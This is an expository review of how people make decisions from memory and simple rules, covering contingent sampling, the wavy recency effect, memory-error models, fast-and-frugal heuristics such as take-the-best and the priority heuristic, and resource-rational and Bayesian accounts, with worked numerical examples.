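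In **contingent sampling**, a person looks at the last few outcomes, recalls earlier occasions when the same sequence had just occurred, and picks the option that did best on those occasions. Newer memories therefore don't always count for more. This is an exemplar model in which the cues are recent events. Hochman and Erev (2013), in *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis*, got the best fit to their data by matching on the last four outcomes.

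Looking for sequences makes sense when outcomes follow patterns. A commuter who notices that her train is always late after two punctual days will predict delays better than one who relies on the last few days. Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev (2015), in *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning*, showed that in many kinds of changing environment, matching sequences works better than relying on the most recent outcomes. When outcomes are random, however, matching only leaves people with a smaller sample of past outcomes to rely on.

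Matching on recent outcomes shrinks the sample most just after a rare event. Suppose a person has watched 40 outcomes of a gamble that pays 10% of the time. If the last four were a win and three blanks, she has probably seen that sequence about three times before, and the chance that it was never followed by a win is about 73%. Once the win is more than four outcomes back, she matches on four blanks, which she has seen about 24 times, and the chance that they were never followed by a win is only about 8%. She should therefore be more willing to gamble some time after a win than shortly after it.

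People do show something like this, which researchers call the wavy recency effect. According to *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), people's sensitivity to a rare event is usually lowest about three trials after it and highest after 12 to 15, as if they thought the event was becoming due again. A four-outcome window can explain the early dip but not the long rise that follows. Plonsky and colleagues also found that the real effect is wavier than sequence matching predicts, and they explained it better by assuming that people sometimes respond to trends as well.

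*Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* reports that rare losses produce the wave only when people also see the results of the options they did not choose. Someone who sees only the results of her own choices may avoid an option after one bad experience and so never learn that it usually turns out well. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect.

Memory may also determine how much an amount seems worth. In the theory of decision by sampling, which Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown proposed in 2006, people judge an amount by comparing it with others that come to mind and counting how many are smaller. Suppose a woman thinks of £3, £6, £10, £25 and £80. A prize of £12 is larger than three of the five, so its value is 0.6, and a prize of £50 is larger than four, so its value is 0.8. The first £12 adds three times as much value as the next £38. Most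 people come across small amounts more often than large ones, so value rises quickly at first and then levels off, much like Bernoulli's logarithm. But the curve depends on a person's memories, so someone who deals in large sums every day should value the same prizes differently.

### Errors that make rare wins look common

The models so far mostly explain why people neglect rare events. In *MEM-EX*, Hotaling, Donkin and colleagues (2022) try to explain why people sometimes give them more weight, even when they learn from experience. In their model, a person stores a separate memory of every outcome she observes, with one store for each option. When she chooses, she draws a few memories from each store and averages them. She then adds a constant to the riskier option's average to reflect her general liking or dislike of risk, and picks the option with the higher total.

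Three errors or biases can affect those memories. She may misremember the value of an outcome, for example by remembering a blank as a win. She may be more likely to recall outcomes that stood out. And a new outcome may overwrite an older one, which gives recent outcomes more influence.

Memory errors make rare wins look better than they are, because a gamble that seldom pays has many blanks that can be misremembered as wins and few wins that can be misremembered as blanks. Suppose one box paid 16 once in ten draws and another paid 2 eight times in ten, so both averaged 1.6. If a person misremembers 3% of the outcomes, she will on average remember 1 × 0.97 + 9 × 0.03 = 1.24 wins from the first box, which raises its remembered average to 1.98. She will remember 7.82 wins from the second, which lowers its remembered average slightly to 1.56.

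Hotaling and colleagues tested this with 326 students, who drew coloured balls from pairs of virtual boxes. Every student saw draws that exactly matched the true odds, so nobody could miss a rare win by bad luck. Some students saw the value of each ball as they drew it. Others learned the values only afterwards and had to match them to the draws they remembered, which should cause more mistakes. This second group chose the riskier box 46% of the time, compared with 40% for the first group. In another comparison, the ball flashed and a tone sounded whenever a student drew the riskier box's rare win, and risky choices rose from 38% to 43%.

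The flashing ball is good evidence that memory or attention affects the choice, because it added no information about the odds. Whether the model has identified the right errors is less clear. When Hotaling and colleagues fitted it, the typical student drew five memories from each store, and the error rate rose only from 2.4% to 3.4% when the values came late. They also added the error mechanisms to explain patterns they had already found in their experiments. Still, for most people, their model predicted choices held back from the fitting better than both rules that maximise expected value and BEAST, a model with a strong record in prediction contests.

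### Judging a probability by what comes to mind

People also have to judge probabilities, and they may do that from memory too. Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2022), in *Memory and Probability*, propose that someone who wants to know how likely an event is tries to recall instances of it and of the alternatives, and then counts how often she succeeded. Instances come to mind more easily the more they resemble what she is thinking of:

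P(recalling memory e when thinking of H) = similarity of e to H / summed similarity of all memories to H.

All memories compete for recall, so she will sometimes recall ones that do not fit. She discards those and estimates the probability of H as its share of the remaining recalls.

This leads people to overestimate a rare event when asked about it. Suppose a woman has seen a list of 40 words, 8 animals and 32 people's names, and has to estimate the chance that a random word from the list is an animal. Let the similarity of two words be 1 if they are of the same kind and 0.5 if they are not. When she tries to recall animals, the animals have a total similarity of 8 and the names 16, so she recalls an animal 33% of the time. When she tries to recall names, the names have a total similarity of 32 and the animals 4, so she recalls a name 89% of the time. Her estimate is 33 / (33 + 89), or 27%,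 but the true figure is 20%.

Bordalo and colleagues ran this experiment with students at Bocconi University in Milan, about 240 for each version. When 20% of the words were animals, people overestimated that share by 2.5 percentage points, a small but reliable error. The kind of words shown with the animals mattered much more. When animals made up 40% of the words, people overestimated by only 1 point if the rest were names, but by 12.7 points if the rest were unrelated words such as "sled", "pure" and "half". With the unrelated words, they thought that most of the words had been animals.

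The theory predicts this because unrelated words don't bring each other to mind, so people find it hard to think of examples of "anything else". In a recall test afterwards, animals made up 66% of the words people listed when the other words were unrelated, compared with 54% when the others were names. People who recalled more animals also gave higher estimates, but this doesn't prove the recalled examples caused the estimates, since both may depend on how easily animals came to mind.

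By contrast, people underestimate unlikely events that nobody mentions. A person who thinks about "causes of death other than floods" will recall heart attacks but probably not tornadoes, which are rare and unlike most of the other causes. Bordalo and colleagues use this to explain why people save too little for unexpected expenses in general but overpay for insurance against a particular one. It may also contribute to the description-experience gap, because a written gamble names its rare outcome and so prompts people to think about it, while a button they learn about by pressing doesn't.

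### Adding up the rewards of remembered items

Recalling past outcomes during a choice takes time, so Nicholas and Mattar (2026), in *Episodic memory facilitates flexible decision-making via access to detailed events*, looked for signs of recall in how long people took to choose. In most of their five experiments, people saw six pictures per round, such as a blue butterfly, each with a gain or loss attached. After a 90-second distraction, they accepted or declined offers such as "blue". Accepting "blue" earned them the sum of the gains and losses attached to all the blue things they had seen.

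A person can work out the value of an offer in two ways. She can recall the pictures when the offer comes and add up the rewards of those that fit it, or she can keep a running total for each colour and each category while she watches. If she keeps running totals, her choice shouldn't depend on how many pictures she remembers.

Remembering the pictures did matter to people's decisions. People took longer to decide in rounds where they later recalled more pictures, and their choices followed the sum of the rewards they remembered slightly more closely than the true sum. In the first experiment, this second effect was less than one and a half standard errors in each of two groups, so it is weak evidence by itself. The slower decisions appeared in both groups and again in the second experiment.

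Nicholas and Mattar then told people either before or after they saw the pictures whether the offers would be about colour or category. People who knew beforehand chose more accurately, by 8 to 9 percentage points, and no longer took reliably longer to decide when they remembered more pictures. They seem to have kept running totals instead. In a more realistic experiment with 21 photographs and a surprise memory test, the more accurate half of the participants took longer to decide when they remembered more pictures that fitted the offer. For the less accurate half, decision time depended only on the total number of pictures they remembered, which suggests that they searched their memories less selectively.

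The task requires people to add up rewards from separate items, so it shows that they can choose this way, but not how often they do so in daily life. The link between memory and decision time might also reflect effort, if careful people both remember more and decide more slowly. But the link remained when Nicholas and Mattar controlled for how well people did on the distraction task.

### Random memories or recent ones

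A person might neglect rare events without recalling any past outcomes at all. She could keep one number for each option and adjust it after every result:

new expectation = (1 − α) × old expectation + α × latest outcome.

With α at 0.9, each new trial cuts an earlier outcome's influence to a tenth of what it was. Rare events then usually have little effect, because most of the time they haven't happened recently. Hertwig and colleagues had already seen signs that recent outcomes matter more. The second half of the draws from each option predicted 75% of choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

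Spektor and Wulff (2021), in *Myopia drives reckless behavior in response to over-taxation*, tested the rule on data from 246 people who had repeatedly chosen among three options. In one version, a safe option always paid 0.6. A moderately risky option paid 2 minus a tax, with a 3% chance of an accident that lost 20, and a very risky option paid 1.5, with a 6% chance of the same accident. When the tax was 0.8, the moderate option usually paid less than the very risky one, and some people switched to the very risky one and had more accidents. It would explain this if people relied on five randomly remembered outcomes, because 73% of such samples from the very risky option contain no accident. But the adjustment rule fitted the overall choice rates about as well.

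When the rule was fitted to each person separately, nearly everyone fell into one of two groups. For 64% of people, α was at most 0.15, which means even distant outcomes influenced their choices. Another 32% had an α of at least 0.85 and relied on only the last outcome or two. People in the second group were more likely to choose the safe option right after an accident, but this effect disappeared one trial later.

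Erev, Cohen and Yakobi (2022) replied in *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption* by comparing the two models on the same data. They gave both models the same rule for random errors, fitted them to each person's choices at some tax levels, and predicted that person's choices at another. Random sampling from memory predicted better for 64% of people. People were typically 16 percentage points more likely to choose an option if it had just given the best payoff. Random sampling reproduced that figure, but the adjustment rule predicted 41 points. People also repeated their last choice about 80% of the time, which neither model reproduced.

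Other evidence counts against recency as the main explanation. Wulff and colleagues found that recent draws had extra influence only when people decided for themselves when to stop. A person who stops as soon as she sees something convincing will look as if the latest draws swayed her, even if she weighs every draw equally. The wavy recency effect is even harder for the adjustment rule to explain, because under that rule an outcome's weight can only fall with time. Still, a sizeable minority of people seem to respond mainly to the most recent outcomes, so random sampling probably doesn't describe everyone.

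### Single memories or the gist

Another objection is that people may rely on memory without recalling particular outcomes. According to fuzzy-trace theory, developed by the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd, people store both the exact details and the gist of what happened, and they prefer to decide by the gist. Someone who has pressed a button many times may remember only that it usually pays nothing. That memory alone would lead her to avoid the 10% chance of 32, and remembering that the other gamble usually pays 4 would lead her to choose it. Choice rates in the standard problems therefore can't show whether people recalled five outcomes or one general impression.

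Some memory models depend less on single episodes than they seem to. Instance-based learning stores one instance for each type of outcome, with a record of when it occurred, so it doesn't need a separate memory of each occasion. The students who learned the value of the balls only afterwards can't have relied on a running average of their winnings, but they could have used a rough count of the colours. Wulff and colleagues note that people have a reasonable sense of how often they have seen each outcome, at least when researchers pool their answers.

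The best evidence that people use single memories comes from choices they could not have prepared for by keeping a summary. In some rounds of their fourth experiment, Nicholas and Mattar told people before they saw the pictures which one offer they would get, for example "red", so a single running total was enough. People chose correctly 78% of the time in those rounds. In the last round, some people were again told of one offer in advance but unexpectedly got offers about other colours and categories too. Their accuracy on the unexpected offers fell to 57%, about the same as in earlier rounds where people learned of the offer only after seeing the pictures. They had relied on a summary when it was enough, but they also remembered enough of the individual pictures to choose without one.

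## Deciding by simple rules that ignore information

A doctor can judge whether a heart attack patient is at high risk by asking at most three questions, without weighing every measurement the hospital takes or recalling how similar patients fared. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, describe this method, which the statistician Leo Breiman and colleagues designed. If the patient's systolic blood pressure falls below 91 in the first 24 hours, the risk is high and the doctor asks nothing more. Otherwise, a patient younger than 62.5 is at low risk. For an older patient, the doctor also checks whether the heart is beating abnormally fast. This method was more accurate than some complex statistical ones.

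A rule like this is a heuristic, because it ignores part of the available information. To describe a heuristic exactly, one has to say what a person looks up and in what order, when she stops looking, and how she then decides. These are the steps for four heuristics and for the weighted-additive rule, which ignores nothing:

| Rule | Search | Stop | Decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | Look at options one at a time | At the first option that is good enough | Take it |
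| Elimination by aspects | Go through features by importance, dropping every option that misses the cutoff | When one option is left | Take it |
| Take-the-best | Look up cues in order of validity | At the first cue on which the options differ | Pick the option it favours |
| Tallying | Look up every cue, in any order | When there are no more cues | Pick the option that more cues favour |
| Weighted-additive rule | Look up every cue and its weight | When there are no more cues | Multiply each cue by its weight, add up, and pick the highest total |

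### Good enough options

Simon proposed satisficing in the 1950s. It suits someone who meets her options one at a time, like a renter who has to accept or refuse each flat before she sees the next. Simon thought people satisfice partly because of the problems they face, not only because their minds are limited. As Gigerenzer and Brighton explain, every chess position has a best move, but neither a grandmaster nor a computer can work through all the sequences needed to find it.

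Deciding what counts as good enough is the difficult part. A renter will search for months if she sets her standard too high, or take a poor flat if she sets it too low. Todd and Gigerenzer concede that setting the standard can itself take a lot of thought. But in their simulations of people looking for a partner, simple ways of learning a standard from the candidates met so far did almost as well as much slower methods.

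Elimination by aspects, which Tversky described in 1972, is a rule for choosing among many options that are all available at once. The encyclopedia entry *Elimination by aspects* gives the example of a traveller who first rules out hotels with fewer than three stars, then those too far from the beach, and then those with poor reviews. She would drop a wonderful two-star hotel on the beach at the first step. Psychologists call such rules noncompensatory because an option's strengths can't make up for a weakness. Tversky concluded that elimination by aspects "cannot be defended as a rational procedure of choice".

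### Four experts and two products

Rules can disagree even when people apply them to the same few facts. Suppose four experts have rated two products, with 1 for good and 0 for bad:

| Expert's validity | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 0 | 1 |
| 70% | 0 | 1 |
| 60% | 1 | 1 |

A shopper who uses take-the-best buys A because the most reliable expert prefers it, while one who tallies counts the good ratings and buys B, which has three to A's two.

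If the experts make their mistakes independently, the best way to weigh their ratings is by odds. An expert with a validity of 90% is right nine times for every time he is wrong, so his opinion multiplies the odds in favour of A by 9. The experts with validities of 80% and 70% multiply the odds in favour of B by 4 and 2.33, or 9.33 together. The last expert rates both products the same, so his opinion doesn't change the odds. If the products seemed equally good beforehand, the odds are now 9.33 to 9 in favour of B, which means B has a 50.9% chance of being the better product.

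Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so this is a weighted-additive rule with log odds as the weights. Without the last expert, the totals are 2.23 for B and 2.20 for A. With all four experts, a shopper who used the validities themselves as weights would think B was well ahead, by 2.1 to 1.5.

The log-odds result is so close that it would reverse if the third expert's validity were 69%. A shopper would need about 2,000 of that expert's past ratings to estimate his validity to within about a percentage point, so in practice she can't tell which product the ideal calculation favours.

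Sometimes take-the-best can't go wrong in this way. Gigerenzer and Brighton report a proof that, when cues are independent, it is optimal if each cue's log odds exceed the sum for all less valid cues. The four experts don't meet this condition. They would if their validities were 90%, 75%, 70% and 55%, because the last three together could multiply the odds by only 8.6, less than the first expert's 9.

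### Effort, accuracy and time pressure

The obvious reason to use a simple rule is that it saves work. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) measured this work by breaking each rule into elementary steps, such as reading a value, adding two numbers or comparing them. A shopper who applies the weighted-additive rule to the four experts reads eight ratings and four weights, multiplies eight times, adds six times and compares once, for a total of 27 steps. With take-the-best she needs three, provided she already knows which expert is most reliable.

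How much accuracy a person loses by ignoring information depends on the choice. In 1985, Johnson and Payne simulated choices between gambles, counting a choice as accurate if it had a high expected value. Ignoring the probabilities and adding up the payoffs worked well when all the outcomes were about equally likely. When some were much likelier than others, it was better to look only at each gamble's most likely outcome. When the researchers removed gambles that were clearly worse than another, some rules did little better than chance. A person who wants to choose well with little effort therefore has to switch between rules, and *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993) argues that people do.

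Time limits change which rule is best. In the 1986 simulation, several heuristics were clearly more accurate than the weighted-additive rule when time was short. Someone using the weighted-additive rule may run out of time before examining every option, while someone who starts with the most important feature will already have compared all the options on that feature.

Payne and colleagues then recorded what information people looked up on a computer before choosing. In two experiments, people adapted to time pressure and to the kind of options on offer, and their behaviour matched fairly well what the simulation had identified as efficient. According to OpenJDM's *JDM Under Pressure*, people short of time can work faster, use less information, or change the order in which they look things up. Jörg Rieskamp and Ulrich Hoffrage found in 1999 that people under time pressure looked up less and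 more often compared all the options on one cue before moving to the next, as someone using take-the-best would. In five studies of shoppers, Dhar and Nowlis's *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral* also found results consistent with a shift towards noncompensatory rules.

People adapt less well when there is no deadline but every second costs them money. In the two experiments of *When time is money*, participants mostly adjusted to this pressure. But those whose goal was to choose accurately had a lower expected payoff than those whose goal was to save effort, presumably because they lost more by taking longer than they gained by choosing better.

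A change in what people look up doesn't prove that they follow a particular rule. Todd and Gigerenzer found searches that fitted one-reason rules, especially under time pressure, but many participants seemed to use more complex strategies or ones nobody could classify.

### Simple rules against regression

If simple rules only saved effort, they should be less accurate than methods that use all the information. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested this in 1999 on 20 sets of real data, with questions such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. They compared heuristics with multiple regression, the standard statistical method for finding the weights that best fit known cases. Each method learned from part of the data and then had to answer questions about the rest. Todd and Gigerenzer give the averages:

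| Method | Cues looked up | Correct on known cases | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| First useful cue in random order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fitted the known cases best but predicted new ones slightly worse than take-the-best and tallying. When Gigerenzer's group asked audiences to guess the result, experienced decision theorists consistently expected take-the-best to be 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate than regression.

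In a larger comparison, take-the-best was about as accurate as regression, but not more accurate. Şimşek and Buckmann, in *Learning From Small Samples*, used 63 data sets and let each method learn from half of the objects. Logistic regression, a version of regression for either-or questions, got 74.7% of new comparisons right, take-the-best 74.3%, the single best cue 73.4% and tallying 72.5%. Tallying was the least accurate with this much training, but it was generally the most accurate when there were only a few cases to learn from.

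Critics have objected that take-the-best only looks simple, because someone must first work out which cues are best. Şimşek and Buckmann's results suggest that this doesn't take much experience. Consider a cue that points the right way 80% of the time. A learner who sees one comparison and assumes that the cue always points the same way will be right 68% of the time. After three comparisons, she will be right 74% of the time, and the most she can reach is 80%. People can also learn from others which cues matter, without any data of their own.

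In 2003 Nick Chater and colleagues tested take-the-best on the German cities against a neural network, a decision tree and two exemplar models, including the generalized context model. Take-the-best matched or beat them all when the methods learned from up to 40% of the cities, and lost when they learned from more. But Henry Brighton pointed out that the test included the cities used for training, which favours methods that fit the known cases too closely. When he tested similar methods only on new cities, take-the-best did better than the others at every sample size.

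### Why ignoring information can help

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain these results by dividing a method's prediction error into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

A method's bias is how far its average answer would be from the truth if it learned from many different samples of the same world. Its variance is how much its answers would change from one sample to the next. Noise is the part of the world that nobody can predict.

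They illustrate this with the daily temperature in London in 2000. A very flexible curve can pass close to the temperatures on 30 randomly chosen days, but it also follows warm or cold spells that had nothing to do with the season. A somewhat stiffer curve fits those 30 days less closely but predicts the rest of the year better. A curve that is too stiff fails to follow the seasons.

The shopper has the same problem if she must estimate the experts' validities. Suppose she has seen ten comparisons by the expert whose true validity is 70%. There is a 38% chance that he was right at least eight times, and a 35% chance that he was right at most six times. If she knows the other validities and estimates his at 80%, she will prefer B by 16 to 9. If she estimates it at 60%, she will prefer A by 9 to 6. This dependence of her choice on which ten comparisons she happened to see is variance. A shopper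 who tallies avoids it by not estimating weights, but she is biased because she always treats a 60% expert like a 90% expert.

Take-the-best also ignores how the cues are related. When two cities tie on the best cue, the next cue may be more or less reliable for them than it is in general. A more thorough version recalculates each cue's validity for the remaining pairs, but on the German cities it predicted new comparisons less accurately than take-the-best. Şimşek and Buckmann found the same tendency across 63 data sets. The simple order was better at some sample sizes and never worse in 35 of them, and it made no difference in another 22.

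Ignoring information can also fail. Gigerenzer and Brighton constructed an environment with unrelated cues whose validities fell off steeply, which should suit take-the-best. The rule had no bias there, but the thorough version still predicted better because its answers varied less. Simplicity doesn't guarantee low variance, so a rule has to be tested in the environment where people will use it. Gigerenzer's group calls a heuristic ecologically rational to the degree that it fits its environment. Tallying, for example, did well in early work when the outcome was hard to predict, the cues were correlated, and there were no more than ten objects for every cue.

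Experience weakens the case for ignoring information. Variance generally shrinks as a person sees more cases, but a rule that leaves out something important will go on making the same mistake. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) offers a compromise that uses a heuristic as the starting assumption of a regression model. The model's predictions stay close to the heuristic's when data are few and can move away as data accumulate. This suggests that ignoring information helps because it keeps a person from trusting a small sample too much, and that giving the information less weight can work too.

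### Recognising only one of two names

The recognition heuristic requires even less knowledge than take-the-best. If a person has to say which of two cities is larger and has heard of only one, she chooses that one. Gigerenzer and Goldstein made this the first step of take-the-best, so people look up other cues only if they recognise both cities. If they recognise neither, they guess.

In a pilot study by Gigerenzer and Goldstein, when Chicago students had heard of only one of two German cities, that city was the larger one about 80% of the time. Suppose a student recognises half of the cities and knows nothing else about them. She can use recognition in about half of all pairs and guesses in the others, so she gets 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65% right. If she then learns the names of all the other cities, she can only guess, and her score falls to 50%. Gigerenzer calls this a less-is-more effect.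 It occurs only when recognition is a better guide than whatever else she knows. Real answers show some sign of it, since American students were slightly better at comparing German cities than American ones.

In Gigerenzer and Goldstein's experiments, people chose the city they recognised at least 90% of the time. The main criticism is that this doesn't show they ignored everything else. A person who has heard of a city usually knows other things that suggest it is large, so she would often make the same choice if she used that knowledge. Todd and Gigerenzer reply that people still chose the recognised city 92% of the time after learning facts that suggested it was small. However, when Thorsten Pachur, Arndt Bröder and Julian Marewski tested people under conditions that favoured the heuristic, other knowledge affected the decisions of half of them.

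Defenders of the heuristic can answer that it is one of several and that people don't always use it. Gigerenzer and Brighton take this view of heuristics in general, but they admit that nobody fully understands how people select one. Without that understanding, it is hard to say what behaviour would count against the heuristic.

### One reason at a time for gambles

Eduard Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig extended one-reason decisions to gambles with stated odds in 2006. In their priority heuristic, a person choosing between two gambles with possible gains goes through up to three steps:

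1. Compare the smallest gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer, choose the gamble whose smallest gain is higher.
2. Otherwise, compare the chances of getting the smallest gain. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, choose the gamble where that chance is lower.
3. Otherwise, choose the gamble with the higher top gain.

In the choice between an 80% chance of 4 and 3 for sure, the smallest gains are 0 and 3. They differ by more than 0.4, so the heuristic selects the sure 3. In the choice between a 20% chance of 4 and a 25% chance of 3, both smallest gains are 0. The chances of getting nothing, 80% and 75%, differ too little to settle the choice, so the heuristic compares the top gains and selects the 20% chance of 4.

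Among the students in Haifa who read the odds, 64% made each of these choices. Someone who maximises expected utility can't make both, because the second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four. Prospect theory explains the pattern with adjustable weights for probabilities, whereas the priority heuristic predicts it without fitting any parameters to people's choices.

The main criticism is that people do trade off payoffs against probabilities, and the heuristic fails badly when the trade-off matters. Offered a 99% chance of 25 or 3 for sure, hardly anyone would take the 3. But the smallest possible gains, 0 and 3, differ by more than a tenth of 25, so the heuristic selects the sure 3. Michael Birnbaum has been its leading critic, and Gigerenzer and Brighton cite him on where it predicts badly. Its inventors reply that they meant it for hard choices, in which neither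 gamble has a much higher expected value. This excludes the example, but it means that people must first notice that a choice is hard. They may be able to do that at a glance, but they would have to use information that the heuristic ignores.

### Shortcuts that explain errors

Kahneman and Tversky also thought people use heuristics, but identified these heuristics mainly by the mistakes they cause. In one study, they asked whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, yet two-thirds of the participants chose the first for most of them. Kahneman and Tversky explained this by availability, the idea that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Words that begin with K are easier to think of than words with K as the third letter.

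Gigerenzer and Brighton object that availability is a label rather than a model. The word can mean how many examples a person recalls or how quickly she recalls the first, and the original study measured neither. When Peter Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer measured both in 1998, with a larger set of letters, neither predicted people's judgements. The judgements roughly followed the true frequencies, but people overestimated low frequencies and underestimated high ones.

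They make the same complaint about representativeness, the idea that people judge how likely something is by its similarity to what they think is typical. Researchers have used it to explain why roulette players expect black after a run of red, and also why basketball fans expect a player who has scored several times to score again. Because it can explain both, it doesn't predict whether people will expect a streak to end or continue. Kahneman and Tversky replied that researchers can measure representativeness, as they can measure similarity, without defining it in advance. The objection to availability has since weakened somewhat, because Bordalo and colleagues' model of recall and probability turns a similar idea into a formula that experiments can test.

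Gigerenzer disagrees with Kahneman and Tversky about which process produces a judgement, how large the errors are, and how often they occur outside the laboratory. Data can settle these questions. The two sides largely agree on some of the facts, since Kahneman and Tversky also said that heuristics often work well, and Gigerenzer accepts that people break the rules of logic and probability.

They also disagree about what counts as an error, which no experiment can settle. For Tversky and Kahneman, a rational person's preferences are consistent. A shopper shouldn't change her mind because a shop calls the same price difference a discount instead of a surcharge. In Tversky (1969), *Intransitivity of Preferences*, people broke another rule of consistency by choosing in predictable cycles, like the renter who prefers flat B to A, C to B and A to C. Todd and Gigerenzer judge a rule by how accurate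 and fast it is in the real world, and by how little information it needs. A rule that looks up cues in random order can produce cycles, but it was still right in about 65% of new cases in the 20 data sets.

That argument is strong for judgements, because accuracy can make up for some inconsistency, but weaker for preferences, which have no right answer. If the renter will pay £10 each time to swap a flat for one she prefers, she can go from A to B to C and back to A, losing £30. Gigerenzer's side could reply that nobody offers her such swaps. That would show that the inconsistency costs her little, but not that her rule serves her well.

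Gigerenzer and Brighton claim that a simple rule can be more accurate than weighing everything, even when gathering and processing information takes no effort. Some readers have taken the fast-and-frugal work to make a weaker claim, that people do about as well as they can with limited brains. The forum post *Fundamentally Flawed, or Fast and Frugal?* presents it this way, as an alternative to the view that evolution left us with faulty mental programming. The two explanations predict different results when a person gets a calculator and plenty of time. If she used a simple rule only to save effort, she should now weigh everything and decide better. But if the rule kept her from reading too much into a small sample, weighing everything won't help until she has seen more cases.

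## The case that people approximate probability calculation

Someone who relies on a few memories or a simple rule may still be approximating a calculation with probabilities, because either method can give nearly the same answer with less computation. Defenders of this view don't claim that people do the full calculation. Griffiths and Chater (2012) point out that exact inference is infeasible in most realistic problems, such as recognising an object or diagnosing a disease.

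People respond to probabilities. In an experiment in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), 46 people each played 100 games with four buttons. One button showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%. After 2 to 15 presses, the player had to say which button was the odd one out. An ideal player starts with a probability of 25% for each button and updates it by Bayes' rule. If button A shows red, the probability that it is the odd one out rises to 0.25 × 0.9 / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 37.5%. If it shows green, the probability falls to about 6%. People found the right button in about 61% of games, compared with 67.8% for the ideal player and 25% for guessing. They clearly used the evidence well, though someone who kept only a rough count of reds and greens might have done so too.

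### Thinking only as long as it pays

If calculation is costly, a sensible person should stop before she has the perfect answer. Lieder (2020) defines rational thinking as the use of strategies that make the best possible use of the mind's limited resources. He took the mathematics from bounded optimality, a framework that Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian developed for AI in 1995. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turned this definition into a method for explaining behaviour. In simplified form, the resource-rational strategy is the one that maximises

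expected utility of the resulting decision − expected cost of the time and computation,

where the choice is only among strategies that a human mind can carry out.

Take the fan who predicts a game by recalling past games between the two teams and going with the majority. The stronger team wins 70% of the time, and a correct prediction earns her £1. If each game she recalls costs her 1p or 2p worth of effort, her average gain is:

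| Games recalled | Correct predictions | Gain at 1p per game | Gain at 2p per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0p | 50.0p |
| 1 | 58.0% | 57.0p | 56.0p |
| 3 | 61.4% | 58.4p | 55.4p |
| 5 | 63.5% | 58.5p | 53.5p |
| 7 | 65.0% | 58.0p | 51.0p |

She should recall five games if recalling each one costs 1p, but only one if it costs 2p. If the prize rises to £10 and the cost stays at 1p, she should recall 21. Relying on small samples can therefore be a good use of effort when little is at stake.

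The fan who recalls one game picks the stronger team 70% of the time, which is how often it wins. Psychologists call this probability matching. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, cite evidence that people match probabilities when the stakes are low and move towards always choosing the better option as the stakes rise. They suggest that people draw more samples when more depends on the answer.

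### Remembered examples as a sample of the world

In 2006 Tom Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to make everyday predictions, such as a cake's total baking time given how long it had already been in the oven. The typical answers were close to those of a Bayesian calculation based on real statistics. Such a calculation combines a prior, which describes what the person expects before seeing the evidence, with a likelihood, the probability of the evidence under each possibility. People probably don't store a full probability distribution of cake baking times.

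Shi, Griffiths and Feldman (2010), in *Exemplar models as a mechanism for performing Bayesian inference*, show that they don't need to. Statisticians who can't do a calculation exactly often use importance sampling: they draw random cases from a convenient distribution and weight each one to correct for where it came from. If the cases come from the prior, the weight is just the likelihood, and

estimate = sum of (value of case × P(evidence given that case)) / sum of P(evidence given that case).

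This is the weighted average that the commuter used to predict how late her train would be, except that the weights are likelihoods instead of similarities. An exemplar model therefore approximates Bayesian inference if the remembered cases are a fair sample of those that occur in the world and similarity is proportional to the likelihood.

Suppose a woman walks into a kitchen where a cake has been baking for 30 minutes, and she remembers cakes that took 20, 40, 45, 60 and 90 minutes. She can rule out the 20-minute cake. If she arrived at a random moment, the chance of finding a 40-minute cake at minute 30 is 1 in 40, and for a 90-minute cake it is 1 in 90. Weighting the four remaining cakes by these chances gives them 33%, 30%, 22% and 15% of the total weight. The weighted median is 45 minutes, so she predicts that the cake will take 45 minutes in total.

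Shi and colleagues simulated people making such predictions about seven quantities, including poem lengths and the reigns of pharaohs, and added up how far the simulated answers were from real people's answers. The total was 8.3 with five memories per prediction, 7.1 with ten and 6.7 with fifty, compared with 6.3 for the exact calculation. These totals use the typical answer of 50 simulated people, and any one simulated person's answer could be far off.

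In 2009, Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues found evidence that people draw a few memories from a larger store each time they make a prediction. A model with five memories could also fit people's predictions well if they knew only five cases, but then someone who made many predictions about cakes would keep giving much the same few answers.

The method fails when the evidence points to something rare. If the cake has been in the oven for 95 minutes, none of the woman's five memories helps. Shi and colleagues accept this limit and expect good approximations only when new evidence doesn't change the probabilities much. Another experiment raises doubts that people calculate exactly even in simple tasks. In *Are we really Bayesian?* (2024), participants learned where coins tended to land and then had to locate them from splashes. They transferred their knowledge less well than an ideal Bayesian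 would.

Shi and colleagues' result makes exemplar models and Bayesian models easier to reconcile. People who compare a new case with remembered ones can behave as if they were calculating with probabilities, even if they don't represent any probabilities. So answers that look Bayesian are not evidence that people did more than compare the case with ones they remembered.

### Simple rules as very strong assumptions

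Simple rules can also approximate a Bayesian calculation. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, added a prior about the cue weights to regression. They assumed the learner knows which way each cue points and expects its weight to be small. A parameter η sets how far from zero the learner expects the weights to be, so a low η is a strong prior.

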